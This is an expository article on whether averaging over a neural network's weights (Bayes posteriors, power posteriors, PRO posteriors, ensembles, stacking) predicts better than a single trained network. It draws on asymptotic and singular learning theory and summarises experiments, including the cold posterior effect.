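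Coulson and Wells ask what this implies for the priors that neural networks induce. They take the outputs of a ReLU network with Gaussian weights of fixed scale, at one fixed input, as the prior for a Gaussian mean. The tails of this prior are too light, so when the true mean is large, the estimate shrinks it too much and has a larger squared error than the observation itself. In a simulation with five dimensions and a three-layer network, the error was noticeably larger than the observation's for large means. With more depth, the problem still occurs, but only at larger means. Giving the overall output scale a heavy-tailed distribution removes the problem. In five or more dimensions, the resulting predictive density also has the smallest possible worst-case KL loss, provided the scale parameter of that distribution is at least as large as the variance of the observation. Their setting is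 far simpler than a network trained on many inputs, but it uses the same isotropic Gaussian prior as most Bayesian neural networks, and the problem there comes from the fixed scale of the weights, not from the averaging.

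## The case for a single solution

In the linear regression example, averaging over the posterior raises test log predictive density by about h²/4 nats per test point, so the gain nearly disappears once the data determine the predictions well. Statisticians have proved similar results for a wide class of models, and these are the main theoretical argument for a single solution. The practical argument is that one network needs much less memory and compute than many. It is doubtful whether the theory covers neural networks, because many weight settings compute the same function.

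### Equal losses to first order

A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix J, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes nearby weights, is invertible. Suppose a regular model has d weights and matches the true distribution at w₀. Near w₀, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's is about ½(w − w₀)′J(w − w₀). With n observations, the maximum-likelihood estimate has a random error with covariance about J⁻¹/n. Each of the d directions therefore adds about 1/(2n) to the expected divergence, so predicting with this single estimate gives an expected excess loss of about d/(2n).

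Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*, carries the expansion to order 1/n² and finds that the plug-in and every posterior predictive with a smooth, positive prior share the leading term d/(2n). They differ only in the 1/n² term, where the plug-in never does better and its disadvantage does not depend on the prior.

Komaki (2015), in *Asymptotic Properties of Bayesian Predictive Densities*, restates a 1996 result that, in large samples, some other predictive density beats the plug-in unless the model's mean mixture curvature is zero. Roughly, this curvature measures how far averages of the model's distributions fall outside the model. Averaging widens a Gaussian prediction, so a Gaussian regression model has positive curvature. A coin model has zero curvature, because an average of coins with different biases gives the same prediction for a single toss as one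 coin with the average bias.

The remaining difference can be too small to measure. With 100 regression coefficients and 10,000 observations, h is about 0.01. Both predictions lose about 0.005 nats per test point, and their losses differ by 0.000025 nats. The difference between their scores on individual test points has a standard deviation of about h/√2, or 0.007 nats, so a 95% interval for the mean difference needs about 320,000 test points to exclude zero. Calibration is also nearly the same, since the plug-in's 95% interval contains 94.9% of outcomes.

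The agreement at order 1/n requires a correct model. Suppose a model for estimating a Gaussian mean assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is v. The plug-in's excess loss over the best available mean is v/(2n), while the posterior predictive's is about 1/(2n). Averaging therefore has lower loss at first order if the data are noisier than the model assumes, and higher loss if they are less noisy. But the wrong variance adds far more loss than either of these terms. With v = 2 and n = 100, averaging improves on the plug-in by 0.005 nats, while correcting the plug-in's variance improves it by 0.15.

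### What happens as the posterior concentrates

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of the large-sample argument, which allows the model to be wrong. They study power posteriors, which raise the likelihood to a power τ before combining it with the prior:

p_τ(w | D) ∝ p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)^τ

A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power τ, and Bayes' rule sets τ = 1. As τ grows, the posterior concentrates around the maximum-likelihood estimate, and as τ falls to zero, it returns to the prior. With a flat prior, τ equals 1/T, where T is the posterior temperature. One theorem shows that, as the sample grows, the predictive distribution for any τ in a fixed range, such as 0.1 to 10, approaches the plug-in predictive, which uses a single parameter estimate.

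Let w* be the weights whose predictive distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which it need not reproduce. The proof relies on two assumptions. First, weights close to w* must give predictive distributions close to the one at w*. Second, the posterior must concentrate, so that the mass outside a shrinking ball around w* falls exponentially, and the maximum-likelihood estimate must approach the same w*. Weights inside the ball then give similar predictive distributions, and weights outside it carry almost no posterior mass. The posterior predictive and the plug-in distribution are therefore both close to the distribution at w*.

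In a simulation, the researchers drew data from a standard normal distribution, estimated the mean with the variance known, and varied τ from 0.01 to 100 over 1,000 data sets. They measured how far each predictive distribution was from the true one and found an almost flat curve over a wide range of τ. Their exact expected excess loss for a flat prior matches Hansen's formula and gives these values in nats:

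| Observations | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 (Bayes) | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.122 | 0.0477 | 0.0500 |
| 100 | 0.0991 | 0.00675 | 0.00498 | 0.00500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00266 | 0.000520 | 0.000500 | 0.000500 |

The advantage of Bayes' rule over the plug-in shrinks from 0.0023 nats at 10 observations to less than a millionth of a nat at 1,000. Very small powers need more data to predict as well. The curves also flattened when the researchers drew the data from a heavier-tailed distribution than the model assumed, and in a regression where half the outcomes did not depend on the inputs. In these cases, more data brought the predictions at every τ closer to the same wrong distribution, so changing τ could not correct the calibration either.

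As a result, the data provide little evidence about which τ predicts best. When McLatchie and colleagues chose τ by cross-validation in small samples, they mostly got one of the two extremes, the prior predictive or the plug-in. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) report in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* that some tuning methods choose an infinite power, which is the plug-in, with a fixed probability no matter how large the sample is.

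The theorem did not apply in one of the same study's examples, a regression that left out a relevant variable. Cross-validation chose powers that shrank roughly as 1/n, so the posterior never concentrated. The omitted variable doubled the noise variance, which the model fixed at 1, and a wide posterior could partly compensate for the missing noise. In this example, a plug-in with a fitted noise variance would gain the same 0.15 nats as before, without averaging.

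McLatchie and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a recommendation to use the plug-in. Suppose a coin's probability of success, θ, is above one half. All n tosses fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate is zero and the plug-in assigns zero probability to success. Its log score is then minus infinity at the first success, and any finite τ would have done better. Similarly, if every toss succeeds, the plug-in assigns zero probability to failure. When θ is 0.9, this happens in 35% of samples of ten tosses. Because such runs are possible at every sample size, the plug-in's expected log loss is infinite for every n, even though it predicts well after almost every large sample.

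Regularisation removes the problem without averaging. With a prior on θ proportional to θ(1 − θ), the MAP estimate after k successes is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which never reaches zero or one. This equals the posterior predictive probability of success under a flat prior. The coin example therefore counts against unregularised maximum likelihood rather than against using a single solution in general. Weight decay has a similar effect in a classifier, because it stops the logits from growing without limit when the network fits every training label.

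### Why neural networks are different

McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions behind their results, and that it is unclear how the results carry over. The assumption that fails is that the posterior concentrates at a single w*. For example, if the true function is zero everywhere, the earlier network a·tanh(bx) fits it perfectly whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These solutions form two crossing lines, and the posterior stays spread along them however much data there is.

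All these settings make the same predictions, so the posterior predictive and the plug-in can still converge to the truth, but the rate at which each converges changes. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to find these rates for models that are not regular, which he calls singular.

The theory replaces the number of weights with λ, the learning coefficient or real log canonical threshold. The prior probability of all weight settings whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε falls like ε^λ as ε shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model with d weights, these settings fill a small ellipsoid with a radius proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains. That paper also uses λ to measure how far a model can be compressed. In the tanh example, the divergence near the crossing is proportional to a²b². The settings with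 |ab| below √ε cover an area of about √ε times a logarithm, so λ is ½ although d/2 is 1.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the main results. The expected excess loss of the posterior predictive is λ/n to leading order. If the model can represent the truth and the prior gives positive density to the perfect solutions, λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. In the example, this loss is 1/(2n), as if the network had one weight instead of two.

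Maximum likelihood does not benefit in the same way. For a fixed b, estimating a raises the expected test loss by 1/(2n), as estimating one regression coefficient would. But maximum likelihood also selects the b for which tanh(bx) best matches the noise in the training data, which raises the test loss further. The posterior avoids this further increase by averaging over the values of b. Watanabe's general formula shows that the maximum-likelihood plug-in has a lower training loss than the true function and a test loss that is higher by the same amount. That amount depends on the best match to the noise among all the perfect solutions.

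In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) write the plug-in's excess loss as C/n, where C differs between maximum likelihood and MAP. The corresponding coefficient for the posterior predictive is λ. In regular models C and λ both equal d/2. In singular models C is generally larger than λ, so the posterior predictive has a lower excess loss to first order, and the ratio between the two losses does not approach one as n grows.

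They tested this with small networks that took three-dimensional inputs. A randomly initialised network of the same design generated the outcomes. They found the MAP estimate by gradient descent, then froze the early layers and used HMC to sample only the last layer, or the last two layers with 18 weights. The table gives the estimated coefficient of 1/n in the excess loss.

| Early layers, final activation | MAP plug-in | Last layer sampled | Last two layers sampled |
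|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, linear | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 5 hidden layers, linear | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 hidden layer, ReLU | 5.34 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| 5 hidden layers, ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling beat the plug-in in every case, by 9% to 58%, but the absolute gains are small. In the third row, the coefficients imply excess losses at 1,000 observations of 0.0053 nats for the plug-in and 0.0031 for sampling. Sampling two layers was not always better than sampling one, possibly because the sampler worked poorly on the singular part. A Laplace approximation to the last layer did far worse than the plug-in, with coefficients above 1,100, so approximate posteriors do not necessarily share the advantage.

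In another experiment, Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a ReLU network with 21 weights at between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on how complicated the true function was. A regular model of this size would have λ = 10.5. If the estimates are right, the exact posterior predictive loses about 0.0006 nats at 1,000 observations, compared with 0.0105 for a regular model. But the estimates are surprisingly low. For the most complicated function, the perfect solutions form a smooth surface, and a loss that rose quadratically away from it would give λ = 8. The estimates also depend on accurate sampling from the posterior.

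These results weaken the large-sample argument for a single solution, but they do not show that averaging beats a single solution for networks trained in practice. The theory describes a fixed model as the amount of data grows without limit. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that its arguments do not directly apply when a model has far more weights than there are observations, which is common in deep learning. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) treats why such models generalise well as an open problem. The formulas can also change when the model is both singular and unable to represent the true distribution, and λ can exceed d/2 under unusual priors.

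The theory's plug-in solution also differs from a trained network. C/n is the excess loss at the global maximum of the likelihood or posterior density, where the search over all weights has found the best match to the noise. Stochastic gradient descent starts from one random point, follows noisy gradients and often stops early, so it may never reach that maximum. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the Bayesian side of the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. A network that stops short of the maximum could have a smaller excess loss than C/n, but the theory does not determine whether that loss is above or below λ/n.

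### An optimised solution and a posterior draw

Jensen's inequality guarantees that a Bayesian average has a log predictive density at least as high as the mean over its members. Those members are posterior draws, and a trained network can be considerably better than a typical draw.

In a regular model with plenty of data, the posterior is roughly a Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ with covariance J⁻¹/n. The total log-likelihood of the training data is lower at a posterior draw w than at ŵ by about ½n(w − ŵ)′J(w − ŵ). This difference averages d/2 nats, or half a nat per weight. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) gives formulas that lead to the same figure. On average, a draw fits the training data as well as the true weights do, while ŵ fits them d/2 nats better because it also fits some of the noise.

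On test data, the draw also has a higher excess loss, d/n, which is twice that of the plug-in. The error in ŵ relative to w₀ and the draw's random deviation from ŵ each contribute d/(2n). Averaging the predictions of many draws removes the contribution from the random deviation. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) compares single draws with the full average in singular models. The full average has excess loss λ/n and a single draw has excess loss (λ + ν)/n, where ν is half the posterior variance of the log probabilities, summed over the training data.

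Someone who can run only one network should therefore optimise it rather than sample it. In the same calculation for linear regression, an average over S independent draws falls short of the full posterior predictive by about h/(2S), while the full posterior predictive beats the plug-in by about h²/4. The average therefore beats the plug-in only if S exceeds 2/h, which is about 20 draws for h = 0.1 and 200 for h = 0.01. Where the data determine the predictions well, a small posterior sample does worse than the plug-in even though the exact posterior predictive does better.

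These figures do not apply to large networks. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the regular formula would put a typical draw 500,000 nats below the maximum, or 10 nats per example. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats per example. The quadratic approximation fails well before a draw fits that badly, and how well a typical draw fits then depends on the prior and on how many directions in weight space barely affect the predictions. Most of the posterior mass can still lie away from the best fit.

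### One forward pass, and a better single network

A plug-in needs one stored network and one forward pass (one evaluation of the network) for each prediction. An average over S complete networks needs S of each. Sampling only the last layer, as in the small-network experiment, needs less storage and computation because all the draws share the early layers. The computation saved by using a single network could go toward a larger model. A single network is also simpler to deploy, because engineers have one set of weights to test, compress and update, though its confidence may still need correcting.

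Weight averaging improves a single network with very little extra computation. Late in training, stochastic gradient descent with a sizeable learning rate keeps moving around a region of low loss instead of settling at its centre. Suppose the training loss in this region rises quadratically from the centre, as ½Σᵢcᵢuᵢ², where uᵢ is the displacement in direction i and cᵢ is the curvature. If uᵢ has variance sᵢ² around the centre, a typical point on the path has an excess training loss of ½Σᵢcᵢsᵢ². Averaging the weights of K independent points divides this excess by K. For example, if the loss at each point is 0.1 nats above the loss at the centre, averaging ten points reduces the excess to 0.01 nats.

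Weights at successive training steps are strongly correlated, so weight averaging uses weights saved at intervals. Keeping a running mean requires memory for one extra copy of the weights but no extra gradient computations. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics collected during training, also need a pass over training data to recompute those statistics for the averaged weights.

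The method also captures part of the benefit of an ensemble. Over a small enough region, the logits are nearly linear in the weights, so the network with the averaged weights approximates an ensemble that averages logits, but needs only one forward pass.

The quadratic calculation overstates the averaged network's gain over a carefully trained one, because lowering the learning rate at the end of training also moves the weights closer to the centre. The averaged network is still a plug-in predictor, so in regression it loses the full h/2 by ignoring the uncertainty in its weights.

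## The case for averaging with weights other than the Bayes posterior

The large-sample argument for a single solution applies when the posterior concentrates on one setting of the weights, w*. If the model is misspecified, w* is only the best single approximation to the truth, and an average over several settings may come closer. Bayes' rule generally doesn't produce that average, even with unlimited data, because it weights each setting by how well that setting alone fits the whole data set.

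### A mixture that Bayes' rule never finds

Suppose a model assumes that outcomes come from N(θ, 1), with θ unknown, while the real outcomes come from N(0, 2), where 2 is the variance. As data accumulate, the posterior for θ narrows around zero and the posterior predictive tends to N(0, 1). Its excess loss is then the KL divergence from the truth to this prediction:

½(2 − 1 − log 2) = 0.153 nats per test point

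More data never reduces this loss, and the nominal 95% interval contains only 83.4% of outcomes. But if θ is distributed as N(0, 1), the variances add and the averaged prediction is N(0, 2), which exactly matches the true distribution of outcomes.

To see why Bayes' rule misses this solution, let θ have a Gaussian mixing distribution with mean zero and variance s². The table gives the average excess loss of the individual settings of θ and the excess loss of their mixture, both in nats.

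| Variance of θ (s²) | Average over individual settings | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 | 0.403 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.653 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.153 | 0.036 |

With enough data, Bayes' rule minimises the average loss of the individual parameter settings, which is lowest when all the weight is on the best setting. After 10,000 observations, a setting whose loss is 0.01 nats per observation higher than the best one's has its relative weight cut by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, even if it does well on exactly the observations where the best one fails. Power posteriors, including cold ones, also weight each setting by its own loss, so they miss the best mixture too.

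Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proves that minimising the average loss also gives the best prediction only if no mixture beats the best single setting. This condition can hold even when the model is wrong. If the truth were N(0, ½), the best single setting would lose 0.097 nats, but no mixture of N(θ, 1) would do better, because every mixture is at least as wide as its members. Averaging therefore repairs only some kinds of misspecification, since it can add spread or peaks to a prediction but can't make it narrower than its components.

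### Objectives that score the mixture

Bayes' rule can be written as an optimisation problem. Let pᵢ(w) stand for p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w). Among all distributions q over the weights, the posterior minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ E_q[log pᵢ(w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)/n

This works because n times the expression equals KL(q ‖ posterior) minus the log marginal probability of the data, which doesn't depend on q. The expression's first term is the average training loss of the individual settings. Its second term keeps q near the prior and has less influence as n grows.

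Several research groups have replaced the first term with the mixture's own loss, −(1/n) Σᵢ log E_q[pᵢ(w)], or with something closer to that loss. Masegosa rewards disagreement between the settings by subtracting, for each training example, the variance of pᵢ(w) under q divided by twice the square of the largest possible value of pᵢ(w). The result is still an upper bound on the mixture's loss, and a more complicated multiplier on the variance makes the bound tighter.

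Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PACᵐ-Bayes*, instead draw m settings from q, average their probabilities and then take the logarithm, which can be a one-line change in code. With m = 1 the objective is the Bayesian one, and as m grows it approaches the mixture's loss.

*Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) optimises the mixture's score directly, but restricts q to a tractable family of distributions. Its penalty can pull q toward either the prior or the Bayes posterior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction on q and always penalises distance from the prior. It calls the solution the PRO posterior. Both methods also work with proper scoring rules other than the log score.

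The last column of the table shows how closely each fit term follows the mixture's loss. It uses networks A, B and C from the first section, weighted equally, which give the label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. It assumes that no setting of the network's parameters gives this label a probability above 0.9.

| Method | Fit term for one training example | Penalty | Fit term for A, B and C (nats) |
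|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes posterior | −E_q[log pᵢ] | KL(q ‖ prior)/n | 1.61 |
| Second-order bound | −E_q[log pᵢ] − Var_q[pᵢ]/(2 max pᵢ²) | KL(q ‖ prior)/n | 1.50 (1.42 in the tighter version) |
| PACᵐ-Bayes | −E[log of the mean of m draws] | KL(q ‖ prior)/(βn) | 0.69 for m = 3, 0.53 for m = 10 |
| Predictive variational inference | −log E_q[pᵢ] | (λ/n) × KL from q to the prior or the posterior | 0.51 |
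| PRO posterior | −log E_q[pᵢ] | KL(q ‖ prior)/λₙ | 0.51 |

The user sets the constants β, λ and λₙ to balance the data against the penalty. In this example, the second-order bounds recover less than a fifth of the 1.10-nat gap between the average loss and the mixture's loss, while ten draws recover nearly all of it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Masegosa starts from PAC-Bayes theory, as do Morningstar and colleagues. This theory bounds the loss on new data in terms of the training loss, with high probability over the choice of training set. Masegosa shows that if one could minimise the second-order bound on the true distribution, the resulting mixture would predict at least as well as the best single setting. Morningstar and colleagues prove that their training objective, plus a slack term that doesn't depend on q, bounds the mixture's true loss. However, their estimate of the slack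 doesn't vanish as the data set grows, so the bound alone doesn't show that the method finds the best mixture.

Lai and colleagues prove convergence, assuming that a single member of their family predicts best. If the model is correct, q shrinks to the true parameter, as the Bayes posterior does. If some mixture in the family reproduces the truth, q converges to that mixing distribution and keeps its width. In the example above, it would approach N(0, 1) for θ. They suggest using the remaining width to test the model, since q would lose that width if the model were correct.

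When some mixture of parameter settings predicts better than every individual setting, the PRO posterior has a strictly lower expected loss than the Bayes posterior once n is large enough, and its predictions approach those of the best mixture. When a mixture can match the truth exactly, the PRO posterior's predictions converge to the truth, and with the log score the coverage of its prediction sets converges to the stated level. When the model is correct, the PRO posterior's loss exceeds the Bayes posterior's by at most a term of order log(n)/√n, although this rate requires additional technical conditions with the log score.

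These theorems give the data much less weight than Bayes' rule does. Bayes' rule corresponds to λₙ = n, but in the theorems λₙ grows only like √n, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 observations, √n/log n is about 11. The dominance theorem also assumes that different parameters always give different predictions, which is false for neural networks.

The upper bound for a correct model may be pessimistic. Suppose the data come from N(θ, 1), λₙ = n, and q is restricted to Gaussians. A large-sample calculation then gives an expected excess loss of about 1/n, the same as if the noise variance also had to be estimated, compared with 1/(2n) for the Bayes posterior. At 1,000 observations the extra loss is 0.0005 nats, a small increase to accept if there is a real chance of reducing the loss by 0.153 nats.

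### Several copies of the model as one larger model

Nobody can write down the density of a PRO posterior explicitly, because the right weight for each setting depends on the whole mixture. The original method therefore simulates a group of interacting settings, or particles, that gradually settle into the right distribution. In October 2026, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, showed that for a fixed number m of particles the group has an ordinary joint density. With the log score it is

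q(w₁, …, w_m) ∝ ∏ᵢ [(1/m) Σⱼ pᵢ(wⱼ)]^α ∏ⱼ p(wⱼ), where α = mλₙ/n

Standard samplers, including HMC, can draw from this density. Averaging over the particles then approximates the PRO posterior with KL error at most of order λₙ/m.

For α = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule applied to a larger model, an equal mixture of m copies of the original. This narrows the disagreement with Bayesian practice, because a Bayesian who suspects misspecification can expand the model and then apply Bayes' rule, and the PRO posterior amounts to one such expansion. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues still distinguish it from mixture modelling, because they remain interested in the original model's parameters and do not assign observations to groups.

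The particle version also has a faster sampler when α is a whole number. The sampler randomly divides each observation's α copies among the particles, in proportion to how well each particle predicts it, then updates all the particles in parallel. On crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s, with 256 particles, HMC took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws and the new sampler took about two minutes. Sixteen particles were enough to predict held-out regions significantly better than the Bayes posterior did.

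### How far the experiments reach neural networks

Morningstar and colleagues tested their objective on networks with three layers of 40 hidden units, trained on 10,000 points from each of three regression problems. They deliberately gave the networks a wrong noise model. The table gives the KL divergence from the true distribution to the prediction.

| Error in the model | Standard variational inference | Second-order bound (tighter version) | PACᵐ-Bayes |
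|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level set too low | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise wrongly assumed constant | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two-branched data, one-peaked noise | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

In the third problem, standard variational inference predicted values midway between the two branches, where there was hardly any data. PACᵐ-Bayes predicted both branches, even though its distribution over the weights had a single peak. When the researchers gave the model a suitable two-peaked noise distribution, the advantage almost disappeared, with divergences of 0.017 for standard variational inference and 0.007 for PACᵐ-Bayes. They did not check whether the remaining difference was due to chance.

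The same researchers also trained networks to fill in the bottom half of an image from the top half, treating the pixels as independent, with a very small fixed noise level. The new objective again improved test log predictive density, though the gains levelled off or reversed when m became too large. In image classification, where the softmax likelihood is a reasonable choice, networks with random weights reached about the same accuracy under every objective.

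Masegosa tested the second-order method on the image collections Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with 20 hidden units. The method's variational versions generally had a lower test loss than standard variational inference, except in classification on CIFAR-10, where no variational method beat the MAP estimate. In a separate experiment, Masegosa started all the members of an ensemble from the same weights and trained them on the same batches, so only the variance term, which rewards disagreement, could make them diverge. They did diverge, and the ensemble predicted better than a single network. This is clean evidence that rewarding disagreement can help, but the experiment did not include a comparison with an ordinary deep ensemble.

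The main experiments with predictive variational inference and PRO posteriors do not average over neural network weights. McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression, and in cross-validation the PRO posterior had a lower log loss and much better coverage than the Bayes posterior. In one of the 2026 experiments, which modeled neutrons scattering off calcium, the Bayesian 68% interval contained only half the observations, and the PRO posterior gave more realistic uncertainty. These results support the theory for models that are known to be too simple, but they are weak evidence about large image classifiers, which rarely lack flexibility.

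### Deep ensembles as equal mixtures

The most common alternative to posterior weights in deep learning is the simpler equal weighting used in deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised in 2017. Each member gets the same weight, whatever its posterior probability. A posterior would weight a region of good solutions by its total probability mass, whereas an ensemble in effect weights it by how often training from random starts leads there. Each member is also a single optimised solution, so the ensemble leaves out the spread of plausible network weights around it.

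Training from separate starts can produce different functions because many functions fit the same training data. Suppose a network computes sin(wx) and all the training inputs are whole numbers. Then w and w + 2π give identical outputs on the training set, but opposite outputs halfway between neighbouring inputs. The training loss has an equally deep valley around each value, and gradient descent with small steps stays in the valley where it starts. Masegosa suggests that random starts are a key source of diversity in deep ensembles. He cites a 2019 study by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan among the evidence that disagreement between models affects how well their combination performs.

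A linear model with more weights than training examples shows when an ensemble samples the posterior. The gradient of the squared error is a combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to all of them. If the starting weights come from the Gaussian prior and the outcomes contain no noise, every trained member is an exact posterior draw. If the outcomes contain noise, each member fits it perfectly, which a posterior draw would not do. With weight decay, this orthogonal part shrinks to zero and every member converges to the same MAP estimate. Ensembles of neural networks trained with weight decay stay diverse only because their loss has many separate minima.

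Deep ensembles do not generally correct misspecification, because each member is trained to minimise its own loss. In the N(θ, 1) example, every member would learn the sample mean, so the ensemble would still predict N(0, 1). Morningstar and colleagues make the same point about ensembles in general, and warn that training the mixture directly without a penalty can overfit badly when the model is flexible.

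When the members are trained jointly to maximise log((1/m) Σⱼ pⱼ), the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of each log pⱼ, and member j has weight pⱼ/Σₖpₖ. For networks A, B and C these weights are 0.497, 0.497 and 0.006. Joint training would hardly correct C's mistake, because A and B already predict the label well. This lets members specialise, which helps if the data contain several patterns that no single network can represent. But if the members merely divide the training examples among themselves, an equal average can't give more weight to the member best suited to a new input.

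### Stacking

Stacking keeps the trained models fixed and fits only their weights in the mixture. Given m models and a set of held-out outcomes, it chooses non-negative weights a₁ to a_m that sum to one and maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ aⱼ pⱼ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The stacking objective is concave, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. The outcomes must be held out because weights fitted to the training data would favour whichever model had overfitted most. Lai and colleagues describe their method as a continuous version of stacking, which they note is known to outperform Bayesian model averaging under misspecification.

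Suppose Bayes' rule and stacking are each used to weight two fixed models, N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), when the truth is an equal mixture of both. Each observation y adds 2y to the log posterior odds of the second model. With equal prior odds, these log odds have mean zero and a standard deviation of about 28 after 100 observations. In 87% of data sets, one model therefore gets more than 99% of the posterior weight, and which model gets it is a matter of chance. The resulting prediction has an expected log density about 0.66 nats per test point lower than that of the true mixture. With stacking, the weights approach equality as the held-out set grows, and this loss goes to zero.

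Stacking can also correct for networks that duplicate each other's predictions. Networks A and B made the same predictions on the two test points in the first section, and C made the opposite mistakes. If those points were held-out data, stacking would give C half the weight instead of a third and raise the mean score from −0.84 to −0.79.

The weights of a deep ensemble usually need less correction. If the members differ only in their random starts, they all have the same expected performance. Because the log score is concave, equal weights then have the highest expected score among all weights fixed in advance. Stacking can improve on them only by using chance differences between the trained networks, which it has to estimate from a finite held-out set. It can gain more when the models differ in architecture or training data.

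### What the alternatives cost

Bayesian updating is coherent, meaning that using the posterior from earlier data as the prior for new data gives the same answer as analysing all the data at once. PRO posteriors lack this property. McLatchie and colleagues note that no simple rule exists for updating one with a new observation, so the user generally has to return to the full data set.

Changing the weights also changes what the mixing distribution means, which matters when predicting several labels together. In the N(θ, 1) example, the best q for single outcomes is N(0, 1), which describes how outcomes vary, not uncertainty about one fixed θ. The joint predictive formula for a Bayes posterior shares one draw of θ across all outcomes. Using that formula with this q for ten outcomes wrongly makes them correlated in the forecast. The forecast loses 1.82 nats on the ten outcomes jointly, more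 than the 1.53 nats lost by predicting N(0, 1) for each. Multiplying the ten separate predictions gives the correct answer here, but it cannot represent real uncertainty that the labels share.

Computation is also harder. Averaging only a few draws also biases the usual gradient, although Lai and colleagues have developed an unbiased alternative. For α below one, the theory of the particle method suggests using about √n particles, which for 50,000 training images means over 200 copies of the network in a single sampler. McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that naive implementations are infeasible for high-dimensional problems.

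A better model may make weights other than the posterior unnecessary. In the N(θ, 1) example, a single solution with a fitted noise variance does just as well as the reweighted average. A regression network can output a noise level for each input, and a softmax classifier can represent any set of class probabilities at a given input. If one setting of the network's parameters can reproduce the true distribution, no mixture can improve on it in the limit of large samples.

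All these objectives measure disagreement on the training data, which is a further problem for flexible classifiers. If two networks give a training label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, the loss of their mixture is only 0.00001 nats below their average loss. When large networks fit nearly every training label, the alternative objectives are therefore almost the same as the Bayesian one and give almost no benefit from diversity, however much the networks disagree on new inputs.

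## Does the exact posterior predict better than an ordinarily trained network?

Aitchison's theorem supports the posterior predictive only if the model and the prior are correct. A neural network with a Gaussian prior on its weights is certainly wrong in some respects, and we cannot tell from theory whether the errors are large enough to matter. To find out, two groups sampled the posteriors of real networks and measured how well they predicted, and reached opposite conclusions.

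### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied a family of distributions indexed by the posterior temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T), where U(w) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log p(w)

At T = 1 this is the Bayes posterior. At T = 0.1 it is the posterior Bayes' rule would give if every training example appeared ten times and the Gaussian prior had a tenth of its original variance. As T approaches zero, all the mass moves to the MAP estimate. The cold posterior effect is the finding that held-out predictions are best at some T below 1. Some researchers raise only the likelihood to the power 1/T, as in the power posteriors described earlier. With a Gaussian prior, the two versions differ only in the prior variance.

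The experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They also used a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

The sampler is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with added noise. At each step it computes the gradient of U on a small batch of examples, moves the weights and adds Gaussian noise with variance proportional to T. At T = 0 there is no noise, so this is ordinary training. At higher temperatures the weights keep moving, and if the steps are small, a long run spends time in each region roughly in proportion to the region's probability under p_T. For the ResNet, Wenzel and colleagues ran 1,500 epochs (passes over the training data), saved 27 networks during the run and averaged their predicted probabilities.

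At T = 1, averaging over the ResNet posterior gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. The CNN-LSTM posterior also predicted worse than its SGD baseline. Cooling the ResNet posterior below T = 0.1 clearly improved both accuracy and log predictive density, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. For the CNN-LSTM on film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also lowered the expected calibration error on both tasks.

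The comparison somewhat favoured SGD. The film-review baseline overfitted after about ten epochs, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score over all epochs, an advantage the sampler did not get. The ResNet baseline used a weight decay coefficient of 0.002, while the sampler's N(0, 1) prior amounts to a penalty at least a hundred times weaker. But SGD still had the better log score when both methods used the same U and the full training set. With few images, the ResNet posterior scored better than SGD, whose score fell far more. That agrees with the regression formulas, in which averaging helps most when data are scarce, but on small sets of film reviews the posterior's score fell faster than SGD's.

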